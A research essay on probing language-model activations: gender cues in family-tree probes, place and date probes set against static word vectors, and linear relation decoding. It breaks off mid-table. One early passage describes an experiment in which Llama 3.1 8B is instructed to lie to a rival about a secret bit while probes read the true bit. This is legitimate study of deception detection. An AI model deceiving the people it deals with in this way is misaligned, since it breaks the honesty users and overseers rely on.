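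None of this shows how much structure was available in the new activations. To find out, one could train a fresh probe on texts with new names and compare it with the original. If the fresh probe did well where the original did badly, the language model had represented the structure and the original probe had failed to transfer. If both did badly, the model might have represented the structure less clearly, or in a form that neither probe could decode. The fresh probe should be tested on names absent from its training texts, because otherwise it could do well by memorising the new names.

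Jayabahu trained probes on prompts that stated the secret bit, then tested them on prompts in which the model had to infer the bit from two quantities. Their AUC fell as low as 0.282, while probes trained on the new prompts reached 1.000 by layer 24. The bit was therefore easy to decode on the new prompts, and the transfer failed because of what the original probes had learned.

But a newly trained probe can also mislead. In another experiment, Jayabahu told Llama 3.1 8B to report the bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival, and trained probes only on conversations with allies. The true bit and the expected answer are always the same with allies, so a probe can learn either, but they are opposites with rivals. Across 14 wordings of the instruction, probes trained separately for each wording had AUCs between 0.080 and 1.000 for the true bit in conversations with rivals. A single probe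 trained on another wording had AUCs between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, the separately trained probe scored 0.080 and the single probe scored 0.986 on the same conversations, although both had scored perfectly on unseen conversations with allies.

A newly trained probe is therefore informative only if its training data separates the relation from the likely shortcuts. For spatial layouts, the data must place each new object equally often on every side of the others and include sentences that mention two objects without relating them.

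## Family trees and the gender of names

The Polar Probe recovers relations best from the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, but its type scores for family trees are already fairly high in shallow layers. Diego-Simón and colleagues think this likely reflects the gender of the names, which the vocabulary embeddings encode.

The way attention works makes this plausible. The probe reads the names in the closing question. The model probably needs at least two layers to carry the word "mom" from "Amelia is the mom of James" to the "Amelia" in that question, one to mark "mom" as belonging to Amelia and another to retrieve it. The name's gender could be available before the first layer. But "shallow" covers more than one or two layers, so the description may also contribute to these scores.

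### Do language models encode the gender of names?

Static word vectors, which don't change with context, can still encode gender. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) found that in these vectors, John was to "computer programmer" as Mary was to "homemaker".

The most relevant evidence for modern language models comes from An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*. They put 470 first names into the same 240 Wikipedia sentences, averaged each name's activations, and trained a classifier to predict whether the name is more common among women or men in US records. It was right for 75% of names in Llama 3.1 8B and for 66 to 77% in three other models. Because the sentences were the same for every name, the classifier could not rely on differences in context. A single direction, calculated from nine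 pairs of words such as "she" and "he", did equally well in Llama, while a random direction scored 47%. Some of the names were ambiguous, so the classifier would probably do better on clearly gendered names like James and Amelia.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes on conversations in which users stated their gender, then tested them on conversations in which users gave only a name. The AUC on this test was 0.989 for Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model. The probes read the activation at the last token of the prompt, so the model must have carried the name's gender forward from the name to that token.

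Neither study examined a name's vocabulary embedding directly, and the evidence about early layers is mixed. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) found that, on one test set, most gender-related neurons in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 were in the first one to three layers. But the paper links these neurons to cues such as pronouns and job titles, and names may work differently.

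In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) added an instruction such as "Sign off as" and a name to writing requests, and averaged the activations over the whole prompt. In Llama 3.2 3B, a probe for the name's gender was at chance on the token embeddings and peaked at 72% at layer 5. The chance score is weak evidence about whether a single name's embedding contains gender, because it may come from the method. A similar probe for gendered styles of writing was also at chance on the embeddings, then reached 96% one layer later. Those styles differed in words such as "maybe" and "lovely", which have embeddings of their own, so the averaged embeddings should have contained some information about style.

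### How much gender is worth

In a constructed example, the first person in each pair is equally likely to be the mother, father, son or daughter of the second. A probe that guesses at random is right 25% of the time. If the probe can detect the first person's gender, only two relations remain possible, and guessing between them is right 50% of the time.

The Polar Probe subtracts one person's activation from the other's, so it has access only to the difference between their genders. If women have the value +1 and men −1, a woman minus a man is +2 and a man minus a woman is −2, so either result reveals the first person's gender. But two women give 0, and so do two men, so for these pairs the probe's accuracy is back to 25%. If half the pairs are mixed, its overall accuracy is 37.5%, the average of 50% for mixed pairs and 25% for the rest. Half is realistic because the training pool has seven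 women's names and six men's, so 42 of the 78 possible pairs are mixed.

If the dataset assigns names to parents and children at random, the names give no information about which of the two people is the parent. That information, which we can call generation, has to come from the description.

| What the probe can read | Mixed pairs | Same-gender pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 25% | 25% |
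| First person's gender | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Difference in gender | 50% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Difference in generation | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Differences in gender and generation | 100% | 50% | 75% |

Even the probe in the last row cannot tell a mother and daughter from a father and son, because subtraction removes the gender that the two members of each pair share. It could distinguish the pairs only if the model represented "mother" as more than a woman plus a parent.

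The Polar Probe's type score is a correlation rather than an accuracy, but gender can raise it in the same way. Suppose the probe reads only gender, and a family consists of a mother, a father and their son. Each parent–child link counts under both its names, so the mother is "mother of" the son and the son is "son of" the mother. The table shows the probe's cosines and the targets, in the order mother, daughter, father, son.

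| Pair | Cosines | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| mother − father | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| mother − son | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1, 0, 0, −1 |
| father − son | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, −1 |

The correlation between the twelve cosines and the twelve targets is 0.35. A probe that read only generation would score 0.71. For a grandmother, her son and his daughter, gender alone scores higher, at 0.71, because each parent–child pair has one male and one female, while generation alone scores 0.58. These are toy families, but they show that we can't tell from the score alone whether a probe has found gender or generation. The best type scores across the five domains were between 0.50 and 0.70.

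### When the description leaves gender out

Using a name's gender can be legitimate. Diego-Simón and colleagues treat "James is the dad of Joseph" and "Joseph is the son of James" as equivalent, but they are equivalent only to a reader who knows that both are men's names. In the second sentence, only the name "James" indicates that he is Joseph's father rather than his mother, so even a language model that understood the description perfectly would need to use the name.

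So a probe that uses gender may be reading information needed to infer the family tree, or a fixed property of "James" that would be there whatever the description was about. The high scores in shallow layers don't distinguish between these possibilities.

### Why the paper's controls miss the cue

The near-zero score of the untrained-model baseline does not rule out the gender cue, because random weights also remove gender from the vocabulary embeddings. A probe could in principle still learn the gender of each name separately, since the pool has only 13 names and some direction in a 4,096-dimensional space will separate any 13 random vectors into women and men. The near-zero score suggests that the Polar Probe did not find such a direction, which is mild evidence that it is not a strong memoriser. But it could still use gender in a trained model, where a single direction already separates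 most women's names from men's.

A better baseline would keep the trained embeddings and randomise everything else. This model would still encode the gender of names but would have no learned ability to read a description, so a type score well above zero would suggest that the probe was using the names. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) includes such a model in its tests of a different interpretability method, and Hewitt and Liang's untrained version of ELMo similarly kept its word vectors.

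The new names do not remove the gender cue either, since each has a usual gender. A probe that had learned where women's names lie in the vector space could classify "Emily" as one without having seen it in training, much as the word-pair classifiers accepted "appliance" because it was close to "device". Gender could therefore explain some of the type score that remained with new names.

The new wordings may make the names more important. "Son of" and "daughter of" both become "offspring of", which omits the child's gender. A reader who didn't know the names could not tell from "Joseph is the offspring of Amelia" that Joseph is a son or that Amelia is a mother. The probe's prototypes distinguish sons from daughters, so if the researchers kept the original labels, the child's gender often had to come from the name. A small drop in performance with the new wordings could then partly reflect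 the gender information in the names.

### Evidence that the probe reads more than gender

Three other results might suggest that the probe reads more than the names. One is that existence scores were close to chance when the researchers removed the learned map. This is little evidence about gender, which was always unlikely to reveal who is related to whom, since a woman can be the parent or child of a man or another woman. Gender should help with relation type, and family trees did score high on type without the map. But spatial layouts also scored high, and their names don't indicate the relation, so the high score for family trees could come from the names or from the description.

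The low overlap between the probe's relation directions and the vocabulary embeddings, already weak evidence against a reliance on names, could also hide a gender cue. The measure averages the squared cosines of the angles between two sets of directions:

overlap = (cos² θ₁ + … + cos² θₙ) / n

Family trees have four relation directions, since siblings have no prototype. Suppose that one of them has a cosine of 0.3 with the embeddings' gender direction, and the other three are at right angles to everything in the embeddings. The overlap is then only 0.09 / 4, or about 0.02, but the probe could still be picking up gender quite well, because a cosine of 0.3 is about 19 times the typical size for two random directions in a space this large. Diego-Simón and colleagues also measured the overlap at the probe's best layer, whereas their suspicion about gender concerns shallow layers.

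The best evidence that the description adds something beyond the names is that the Polar Probe's scores peak in the middle layers, around layers 12 to 15 of 32. If the names were the only source, there would be no obvious reason for the scores to be higher there than in the shallow layers. Gender might become easier to read with depth, but Van Koevering and Field's gender probe peaked at layer 5 of 28 and did worse in most later layers. This is only a rough comparison, because they used a smaller Llama model and averaged over the whole prompt.

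The context could still be adding information about gender, though. Words like "mom" and "son" indicate a person's gender as well as their generation, and the model may combine this with information from the name. The increase is therefore good evidence that the probe uses context, but weaker evidence that it detects who is the parent.

### Scoring gender and generation separately

The easiest way to find out would be to score the two parts of each relation separately, which needs no new texts or training. *CLUTRR* (2019), a benchmark for reasoning about families, already defines "grandfather", for example, as a gender-neutral grandparent relation plus the gender of one person. For the Polar Probe, one could count "mother" and "father" as "parent" and "son" and "daughter" as "child", then check how often the probe chooses correctly between "parent" and "child". Chance would be 50%, and the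 gender of the names would not help.

Same-gender pairs would be an especially useful test. For a mother and daughter, the difference in gender is zero, so a probe that relied on it would have no signal to use. If the probe did well on mixed-gender pairs and badly on same-gender pairs, it would probably be relying on gender.

In an example from Pashby, language models can get the gender of a relation right but its structure wrong. Adam is married to Kevin, whose parent is Iris, so Adam is Iris's son-in-law. All four models got this right in ordinary words. With invented words for the relations, three answered "husband" and one "brother-in-law". All four wrong answers had the right gender, which the prompt stated separately. This is only one family, but a single score for the complete relation would not show whether the models got the gender or the structure wrong.

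### Measuring what the name contributes

One could measure the cue directly by training the Polar Probe on the trained model's vocabulary embeddings, without any description. The same names should appear in different positions across the graphs, so that the probe could not learn which people are usually parents. Any type score above chance would then have to come from the names. Similar baselines exist for static word vectors, and *World Properties without World Models* (2026) includes a script that runs one on any set of labelled examples.

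It would be tempting to subtract this score from the ordinary one and credit the rest to context. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, explain why this can mislead. An activation may have lost something that was in the embedding while gaining something from context, and a simple subtraction lets the loss hide the gain. They instead give the embedding to both probes:

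gain from context = score(embedding and activation) − score(embedding and zeros)

Because both probes now receive the embedding, the comparison measures only what the activation adds to it. In ELMo, simple subtraction had given estimates of 0.20 bits of added information about part of speech for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second. With the embedding in both probes, the estimates were 0.22 and 0.20, so the difference between the layers was half as large.

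For family trees, both probes would receive the embeddings of the two names. The embeddings would already supply the gender of each name, so the activations could improve the score mainly by adding information about generation. The method would also show whether the high scores in shallow layers reflect anything beyond the names. It would not show whether the original Polar Probe relies on gender, because a probe can use a cue even when better information is available.

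### Neutral and invented names

Another approach is to use names that don't indicate gender, such as Alex or Sam, and state each person's gender in the description. Pashby's family descriptions already use suitable wording, such as "Ben is male" and "Ben is a parent of Eric", but the names still match the stated gender.

A language model may associate a gender with names that people consider neutral. *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (2024) found that models classified most of its gender-neutral names as male. Inventing names doesn't solve this. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), researchers asked ChatGPT to continue sentences about people with made-up names. ChatGPT used feminine pronouns 71% of the time for names ending in a vowel, such as Pelcra, and 25% of the time for names ending in a consonant, such as Pelcrad. For Vicuna,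 an open model, the figures were 40% and 2%. *MacBehaviour* (2024) found the same tendency in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B.

The names do not have to be perfectly neutral. If Alex is a woman in half the families and a man in the other half, the gender the model associates with the name does not predict Alex's gender in a given family. The training and test families each need this balance, because otherwise the probe could still learn to rely on that association. Short, familiar names that both women and men use would be better than invented names, which the model may also split into several tokens. Diego-Simón and colleagues chose names that are single tokens.

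A probe that did well on these families would have to get gender from the description. If it did much worse on them than on families with ordinary names, the gender of the names had probably been helping it.

### Names that contradict the description

The strongest test would use a name that points to the wrong answer, as in "James is female. James is the mother of Joseph." A probe that relied on the usual gender of the name would predict "father" or "son", and one that relied on the description would predict "mother".

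The names now suggest the wrong genders, so a probe that relies on them should become much less accurate. In the constructed example above, a probe that used only the difference in the names' usual genders was right for 50% of mixed pairs. If the description reversed everyone's gender, that probe would be right for none of them. It would still get 25% of same-gender pairs right by guessing, so its overall accuracy would fall from 37.5% to 12.5%, well below chance. A probe that read the family tree from the description should do about as well as before.

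*Do They Understand Them?* (2025) shows how such a dataset could be built. Its dataset has 19,800 examples that combine male, female and neutral names with different pronouns, including mismatched pairs. The task is to infer a person's gender identity from the pronoun, even when the name suggests a different one.

But the language model may also rely on the name. In an example from *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), the context gave Elizabeth's pronouns as he/him, but a model then wrote that Elizabeth was a girl. An and colleagues found that mentioning an occupation changed the gender representation of ambiguous names more than that of strongly gendered ones, so the representation of a name like James may be particularly hard to change.

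Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, found a similar problem with occupations. They trained a Dutch version of BERT from scratch and used gendered words to find the side of its activation space that corresponds to each gender. They then tested sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"). The activation for the occupation matched the pronoun's gender far more often when the pairing was stereotypical. Job titles that can refer to anyone tended to stay on the male side even when the sentence was about a woman.

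Other models might not fail. In Dai and colleagues' texts about a nurse and a chief executive, a stereotype in the wrong direction hardly affected accuracy. Klein and colleagues' model was trained only on Dutch, and their result concerns only one way of reading gender from its activations.

Asking the language model about each family as well would therefore be important. If it answers that James is Joseph's mother while the probe predicts "father", the model has the right relation and the probe has probably relied on the usual gender of the name. If both give "father", the probe may be reading the model's representation correctly, and the model itself may be wrong.

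## Places and dates decoded from static word vectors

In the family trees, the gender of a name lets the probe bypass the description it is supposed to read. With place names, there may be no description. If the input is only "Los Angeles" and a probe puts it in the right place on a map, the information must come from what the language model learned about that name in training. The model may have arranged places into something like a map, or it may only have learned which words tend to appear with which names.

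*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) argued that Meta's Llama 2 models contain linear representations of places and dates. Static word vectors are a natural check on this claim because they record only which words occur together.

### A map of the world in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark collected the names of 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures. They ran each name through Llama 2, recorded the activation of its last token, and trained a linear probe to predict the latitude and longitude of the place or the year in which the person died. They scored the probe on names held out of training, using R²:

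R² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always answering the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always answers the average scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that has a negative score. Oslo, Tromsø, Nairobi and Mombasa have latitudes of about 60, 70, −1 and −4 degrees. A probe that was off by 10 degrees (about 1,100 km) on each city would still score 0.91.

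The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, reached 0.91 for places and 0.84 for year of death, compared with 0.88 and 0.79 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Scores rose with model size and through the first half of the layers, and more complex probes did little better than linear ones. Adding a question such as "What is the latitude and longitude of" before the name made almost no difference, so the information can be decoded without a request for it. The Polar Probe likewise did only slightly worse without its domain prompt. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores more than the researchers expected.

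Gurnee and Tegmark also saw a way in which the map might not be the model's. Suppose that Llama 2 had one direction for being in Norway, an unrelated one for being in Kenya, and so on. A probe could then calculate

latitude = 65 × (in Norway) − 2.5 × (in Kenya) + …

This would put every place at the centre of its country. But the model would encode only which country each place is in, and the probe would have learned the countries' locations from its training labels.

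Gurnee and Tegmark tested the probe on places in countries missing from its training data, holding out one country at a time. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Chance is 0.5. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the place's country was missing from training. When they held out a century of historical figures, the error hardly changed (0.115 to 0.119). The probe tended to get a missing country's relative position right but not its absolute position. They took this as weak evidence that the model has its own map and that the probe memorises how to convert it to latitude and longitude.

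### The same probe on static word vectors

Earlier work gave some reason to suspect that word vectors could do much of this. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained linear probes to locate 3,527 cities. Compared with a control task that used shuffled coordinates, the error was 50% lower with Word2Vec, a method for learning static word vectors, and 36 to 56% lower with versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. With every model, the probes were typically off by thousands of kilometres, which Gurnee and Tegmark attribute to the models' small size.

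In *World Properties without World Models*, Elan Barenholtz repeated the comparison on Gurnee and Tegmark's places and people, using the same split into training and test names. Barenholtz averaged the static vectors of the words in each name and trained the same kind of probe on these averages. Across three sets of word vectors, R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Barenholtz's probes on Llama 2 7B scored 0.87 and 0.78, close to the published scores.

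The table compares several sources of information on the same test names. The middle column gives the correlation between predicted and true coordinates within each country.

| Information given to the probe | R², latitude / longitude | Correlation within countries | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe vectors, averaged over the name | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Llama 2 7B, layer 0 | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.31 |
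| Llama 2 7B, vocabulary embeddings averaged over the name | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B, layer 24 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.78 |
| No probe, only the true country or century | 0.96 / 0.97 | None | 1.00 |

At layer 0, the model has not yet processed anything, so the activation is the vocabulary embedding of the name's last token. That token may be only a small part of the name, which puts layer 0 at a disadvantage. Averaging the vocabulary embeddings of all the name's tokens brings Llama 2 to about the level of the static vectors. The further rise in its score, from about 0.5 to between 0.8 and 0.9, must come from the layers, and pooling the parts of a name does not explain it.

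The layers could be identifying which person or place the name refers to. Averaging the vectors for "Carl" and "Sagan" brings in information about other people called Carl, whereas a language model can identify the astronomer from his full name. Barenholtz therefore also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which learns one static vector for each person or place with a Wikipedia article. It had vectors for 89% of the places and 63% of the figures.

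On the names that had entity vectors, those vectors scored 0.79 for both latitude and longitude, compared with 0.89 and 0.90 for Llama 2 7B. For year of death they scored 0.80, and Llama 2's 0.82 was not reliably higher. So fixed associations are enough to produce most of the probe's performance once the entity a name refers to is known. But the comparison favours the entity vectors, because each is already matched to the correct entity, while Llama 2 has to identify the entity from the name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the datasets.

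R² also understates the language models' lead on places. Llama 2's median error was 758 km, compared with 2,448 km for the entity vectors. Pythia 2.8B, a smaller language model, had about the same R² as the entity vectors but a median error of 1,192 km. R² squares the errors, which gives the largest ones the most weight, so Pythia must have made more very large errors than the entity vectors did, despite its lower median.

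### What knowing only the country is worth

In the four-city example, a probe that used only the country would predict a latitude of 65 degrees for Oslo and Tromsø and −2.5 for Nairobi and Mombasa. It would score 0.99 without any information about which Norwegian city is further north.

Barenholtz did this calculation for the whole dataset, predicting that each place lies at the average position of the training places in its country. This group-mean oracle, shown in the last row of the table, scored higher than any probe. It is called an oracle because it is given the true country, which a probe would have to infer. The equivalent for historical figures, which is given only the century of death, scored 1.00 to two decimal places, since an error of 50 years is small compared with a range of nearly 3,000 years.

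A high R² can therefore come entirely from coarse sorting. Nor does a high R² show that the model represents how countries lie relative to each other, because the training labels supply each country's position. Barenholtz also replaced each of the probe's predictions from Llama 2 with the average prediction for the place's true country. R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, even though this discarded the probe's predictions about positions within countries. Some of the gain probably came from correcting places that the probe had put in the wrong country.

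Yet Llama 2 does seem to encode more than a place's country. Differences within countries contribute little to the total error of a probe trained on the whole world, so training does little to make the probe pick them up. When Barenholtz removed everything predictable from the country and trained a new probe on what was left, the correlations within countries rose from 0.35 and 0.23 to 0.55 and 0.53. Also removing what GloVe vectors could predict lowered them only to 0.46 and 0.39. A linear probe therefore can't recover most of this finer information from GloVe. This is some of the best evidence that the language model encodes more than GloVe does.

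Gurnee and Tegmark also trained probes on places in the United States alone, where knowing the country does not help. R² was 0.80 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.86 for the largest. But a probe could still rely on the state, as it could on the country in the world dataset, and some names reveal the state. About a quarter of the entries in the world dataset, which supplied some of the US places, ended with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote these as "Iowa's Dallas County", so that the probe would not read the activation of the state's name. But attention can still carry information about "Iowa" forward to "County". For places within New York City, R² was only 0.36 for the largest model, perhaps because many of them are obscure.

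Newer models also seem to identify countries better than cities when they answer questions. Truong, Lau and Qi (2026), in *GPSBench*, tested 14 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without tools or step-by-step prompting. The models were good at identifying countries, but even the best named the city at given coordinates only 23% of the time. That task is demanding, and a model could represent roughly where a small town is without being able to name it from its coordinates.

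One could test how much of the map comes from the probe by assigning each country a fixed random position, as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks assign each word a random label. Barenholtz's test places come from 273 countries and territories, and a probe on Llama 2 7B has 4,096 weights for each coordinate, so it may have enough capacity to learn a map in which Norway and Peru have swapped places. If the probe did as well on the scrambled map as on the real one, its score on the real map would be evidence only that the model encodes which country each place is in. Liétard and colleagues' control doesn't test this, because they shuffled the coordinates of individual cities, which also separates cities in the same country.

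### Continents the probe has never seen

Holding out a country leaves its neighbours in the training data, so a probe trained on Spanish places can put Portuguese ones nearby because their names have similar associations. Barenholtz made the test harder by holding out whole continents.

None of the three representations passed this test. R² for latitude and longitude was −0.22 and −0.64 with Llama 2 7B, −0.52 and −0.89 with GloVe, and −0.03 and −0.68 with entity vectors. When the Americas were left out of training, the typical error in longitude with Llama 2 was 152 degrees, where 180 degrees would be the opposite side of the world.

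The language models did better with dates. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods and held out each in turn. R² was 0.19 for Llama 2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but −0.11 for GloVe and −0.27 for the entity vectors. These scores are low. But the entity vectors had matched Llama 2 on a random split, so the difference suggests that Llama 2's representation of time is somewhat more general.

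The continent test is severe because the Americas have nearly all the places with strongly western longitudes, so a probe trained without them must predict values unlike any in its training data. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) also point out in *More than Correlation* that a probe trained on squared errors treats 180 degrees east and 180 degrees west as far apart, although they are the same line. The failure is therefore strong evidence against a flat map that one linear formula can decode everywhere, but the model could still have a curved map or several regional ones.

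### How word statistics can produce a map

Static vectors may contain more geometry than a list of countries. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the assumption that how often two places or dates appear together in text depends, apart from how common each one is, only on how far apart they are:

P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance between i and j)

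P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, P(i) and P(j) are their overall frequencies, and C is a function of distance. In real text, C is larger when the words refer to places or times that are close together.

Karkada and colleagues prove that when dates are evenly spaced and C falls off exponentially, the components of word vectors trained on these statistics are waves. The strongest component changes steadily from the earliest date to the latest. The next has its peak or trough in the middle, and later ones are weaker and oscillate faster. A linear probe can approximate the date by adding these waves together, and each extra wave improves the estimate. The researchers found the predicted shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of a large language model. For US states, which are not evenly spaced, the strongest components varied gradually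 across the map.

The pattern does not depend on the dates or places appearing together. Karkada and colleagues deleted all the statistics on how often one month's name occurs near another's, and the month vectors still formed a circle in the right order. The information came from other words, since "ski" tends to appear near "December" and "beach" near "August". Barenholtz found similar cues to location. The vectors of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", those of western places were closer to the names of American universities, and those of southern places were closer to words such as "dengue".

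So a map and a set of word associations can be compatible explanations. If nearby places share more vocabulary than distant ones, their word vectors will have a relational geometry, and a language model trained on the same text could acquire it. But GloVe's correlations of 0.06 and 0.05 within countries suggest that averaged word vectors have little of this geometry at a fine scale. The theory may also explain the failure on unseen continents, because a sum of waves fitted to one part of a line can give wrong values beyond it.

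### Stories that never name the emotion

The same baseline can test whether removing a telltale word rules out a lexical shortcut. In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has activation directions for different emotions. As evidence that these directions represent emotions and not just emotion words, they used stories written under a prompt that banned the emotion's name and synonyms.

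The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used a replication with 12 emotions. Representing each story by the average of its static word vectors was enough to pick the right emotion for 41 to 51% of stories on new topics, compared with 8% for random guessing. The ban removes the word "desperate" but leaves the vocabulary that goes with it. In one of the original examples, a desperate man faces arrest and has lost his job and his wife.

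Stories written to convey an emotion without naming it may be unusually rich in such vocabulary. Barenholtz therefore also tested Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions. The average AUC was 0.79 to 0.82, and removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered it by only about 0.01.

### What happens when researchers change the activations

Barenholtz concludes that high scores and success on new names are not enough to establish that language models have a map, but does not conclude that they lack one. The comparison with static vectors also does not show whether a model uses the information, which researchers test by changing the activations.

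Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron in Llama 2 7B whose activity tracked release dates, and setting it to different values changed the decade that the model gave for a song, a film and a book. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, found directions in Llama 2 13B that predict a person's year of birth. As they moved the activations further along one of these directions, the model's answer for Karl Popper went from the correct 1902 to 1929, 1957 and 1968. Across 100 people, the rank correlation between the size of the change to the activations and the year in the answer was 0.84.

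This is good evidence that the model uses an ordered representation, though not necessarily one specific to birth years. The same changes shifted answers about year of death, with a correlation of 0.68. That could be reasonable, since people born later usually die later. But the side effects extended to unrelated properties, and Heinzerling and Inui suggest that some directions may represent numerical size in general.

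Chen and colleagues used a probe to move the activations of city names in GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. When they moved a city's activations away from its true coordinates, the model's accuracy in naming its country fell almost to zero. Moving the activations closer improved accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points. They also moved Tokyo's activations towards Buenos Aires and used a separate classifier to read the country from the model's final layer. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and the score for Japan fell, but the classifier's answer did not change.

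These results suggest that the model uses the information the probe decodes, but not that it uses a map of where places are. If GPT-Neo had only a separate direction for each country, the probe's latitude and longitude directions would be combinations of those country directions, and moving the activations along latitude or longitude would still change which country the model named. A better test would move a city within its own country, for example by shifting Oslo to the far north of Norway, and then ask the model which cities are nearby.

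## Factual relations: decoding the relation, the subject or the name

A probe for latitude needs only one fact about each place, but a decoder that gets "Canberra" from the model's activation for "Australia" has to pick out the capital rather than, say, the largest city or the currency. As with places and dates, the input text does not state the answer. The decoder may have found how the language model represents "capital of", or it may have found a word that the model strongly associates with Australia. With people, it may have relied on the form of the name, as someone might guess from Astrid Lindgren's name that she was born in Sweden.

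### A linear map for each relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, proposed that models often get from a subject to an answer by something close to a linear calculation. For a relation such as "plays the instrument", their linear relational embedding is

answer activation ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the activation at the last token of the subject, such as "Miles Davis", usually at an intermediate layer. W is a matrix, b is a fixed vector and β is a single number. The result approximates the final activation, from which the model predicts the next word, "trumpet". Multiplying by a matrix and adding a fixed vector is called an affine map.

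The researchers calculate W from the model's slopes instead of training it on labelled answers. Each slope measures how much one number in the final activation would change if one number in s changed slightly, and the table of these slopes is called the Jacobian. For a one-dimensional example, suppose the model turns an input of 2 into an output of 10, and the slope there is 3. The straight-line approximation is 10 + 3(s − 2), or 3s + 4, so W is 3 and b is 4. For each relation, the researchers average W and b over eight examples. They include β because these slopes underestimate how much the output changes from one subject to another. They set β to 2.25 for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

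Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map's top prediction matches the language model's own, counting only the first token of the answer. Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, using only facts that the model got right. Faithfulness averaged 59% and exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations. With β set to zero, the map gives the same answer for every subject, and average faithfulness fell to 17%. For company CEOs, faithfulness stayed below 6%, although GPT-J could name dozens of them.

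The activation s comes before the words "plays the", so it cannot contain them. The researchers' prompts began with examples of the relation, but the maps worked about as well on activations from prompts that contained only the subject. The user therefore supplies the relation by choosing which map to apply. It remains unclear how much of the relation the map contains.

Hernandez and colleagues also inverted the maps to calculate what to add to the activation for "Miles Davis" so that the answer should become "guitar", and then checked GPT-J's prediction. These edits succeeded 81% of the time on average, which is good evidence that the model uses this information. But success required only that the answer to this one question change. The edit approximates the difference between the activations for Miles Davis and a guitarist such as Cat Stevens, so it might also have changed the model's answer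 about Davis's birthplace, which an edit specific to instruments should not do.

### Applying one relation's map to another

If a map encodes a particular relation, it should work poorly on others. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik et al., 2025) tested this by applying each map to the subjects of every other relation and counting correct answers, first with the original 47 relations and then with a set of 79 that deliberately included similar ones.

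Most maps did best on their own relation, but many also worked on others. Maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were interchangeable, with scores of around 0.65. The occupation map did better on characteristics than the characteristic map did. Maps that give a country as the answer also worked on each other's relations, although their subjects ranged from landmarks to languages.

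Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly extract broad properties, such as country or gender, rather than specific relations. The gender result is weaker evidence than it looks, because always giving the more common of the two possible answers would score at least 0.5. The country result is more convincing because there are many more possible answers.

Some maps transferred for less interesting reasons. The map for a word's first letter also worked on superlatives, probably because "largest" and "large" can begin with the same token. In another group of relations, the map could copy the answer from the subject, such as the mathematician in the name of a theorem. In these cases, the map can work without the relation or a shared property like country.

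The properties can also be narrower than their names suggest. Gender split into two groups, one for roles such as occupations and one for the names of actors, scientists and other people. Relations involving age, such as those between "sheep" and "lamb" or "interns" and "young", did not transfer to each other at all.

A map from a landmark to its associated country may be enough to answer a question about the landmark. The Eiffel Tower is strongly associated with France, which is the correct answer for both "is located in" and "was built in". Success on such subjects therefore can't show whether the map distinguishes the two relations.

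### Predicting success without the relation

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) asked why the maps work much better for some relations than for others. They suspected that it depends on how readily the subject evokes the answer, and built a tool called the entity lens to measure this.

The lens uses the same kind of slopes as Hernandez and colleagues' maps, but takes them from the neutral prompt "{} is known for", with other entities of the same type in the blank. For a country, it averages the slopes over other countries and applies the result to the country's activation to rank every token in the vocabulary. The researchers then looked up the rank of the answer that the model gives when asked about a relation such as "capital of", which they had not used to build the lens.

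The table shows some of their results for OLMo 3 7B. The ranks are calculated from the published scores, which are medians on a logarithmic scale.

| Relation | Faithfulness of the relation's map | Typical rank of the answer in the lens | Subjects per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| City to country | 0.89 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Country to capital | 0.88 | 7 | 1.0 |
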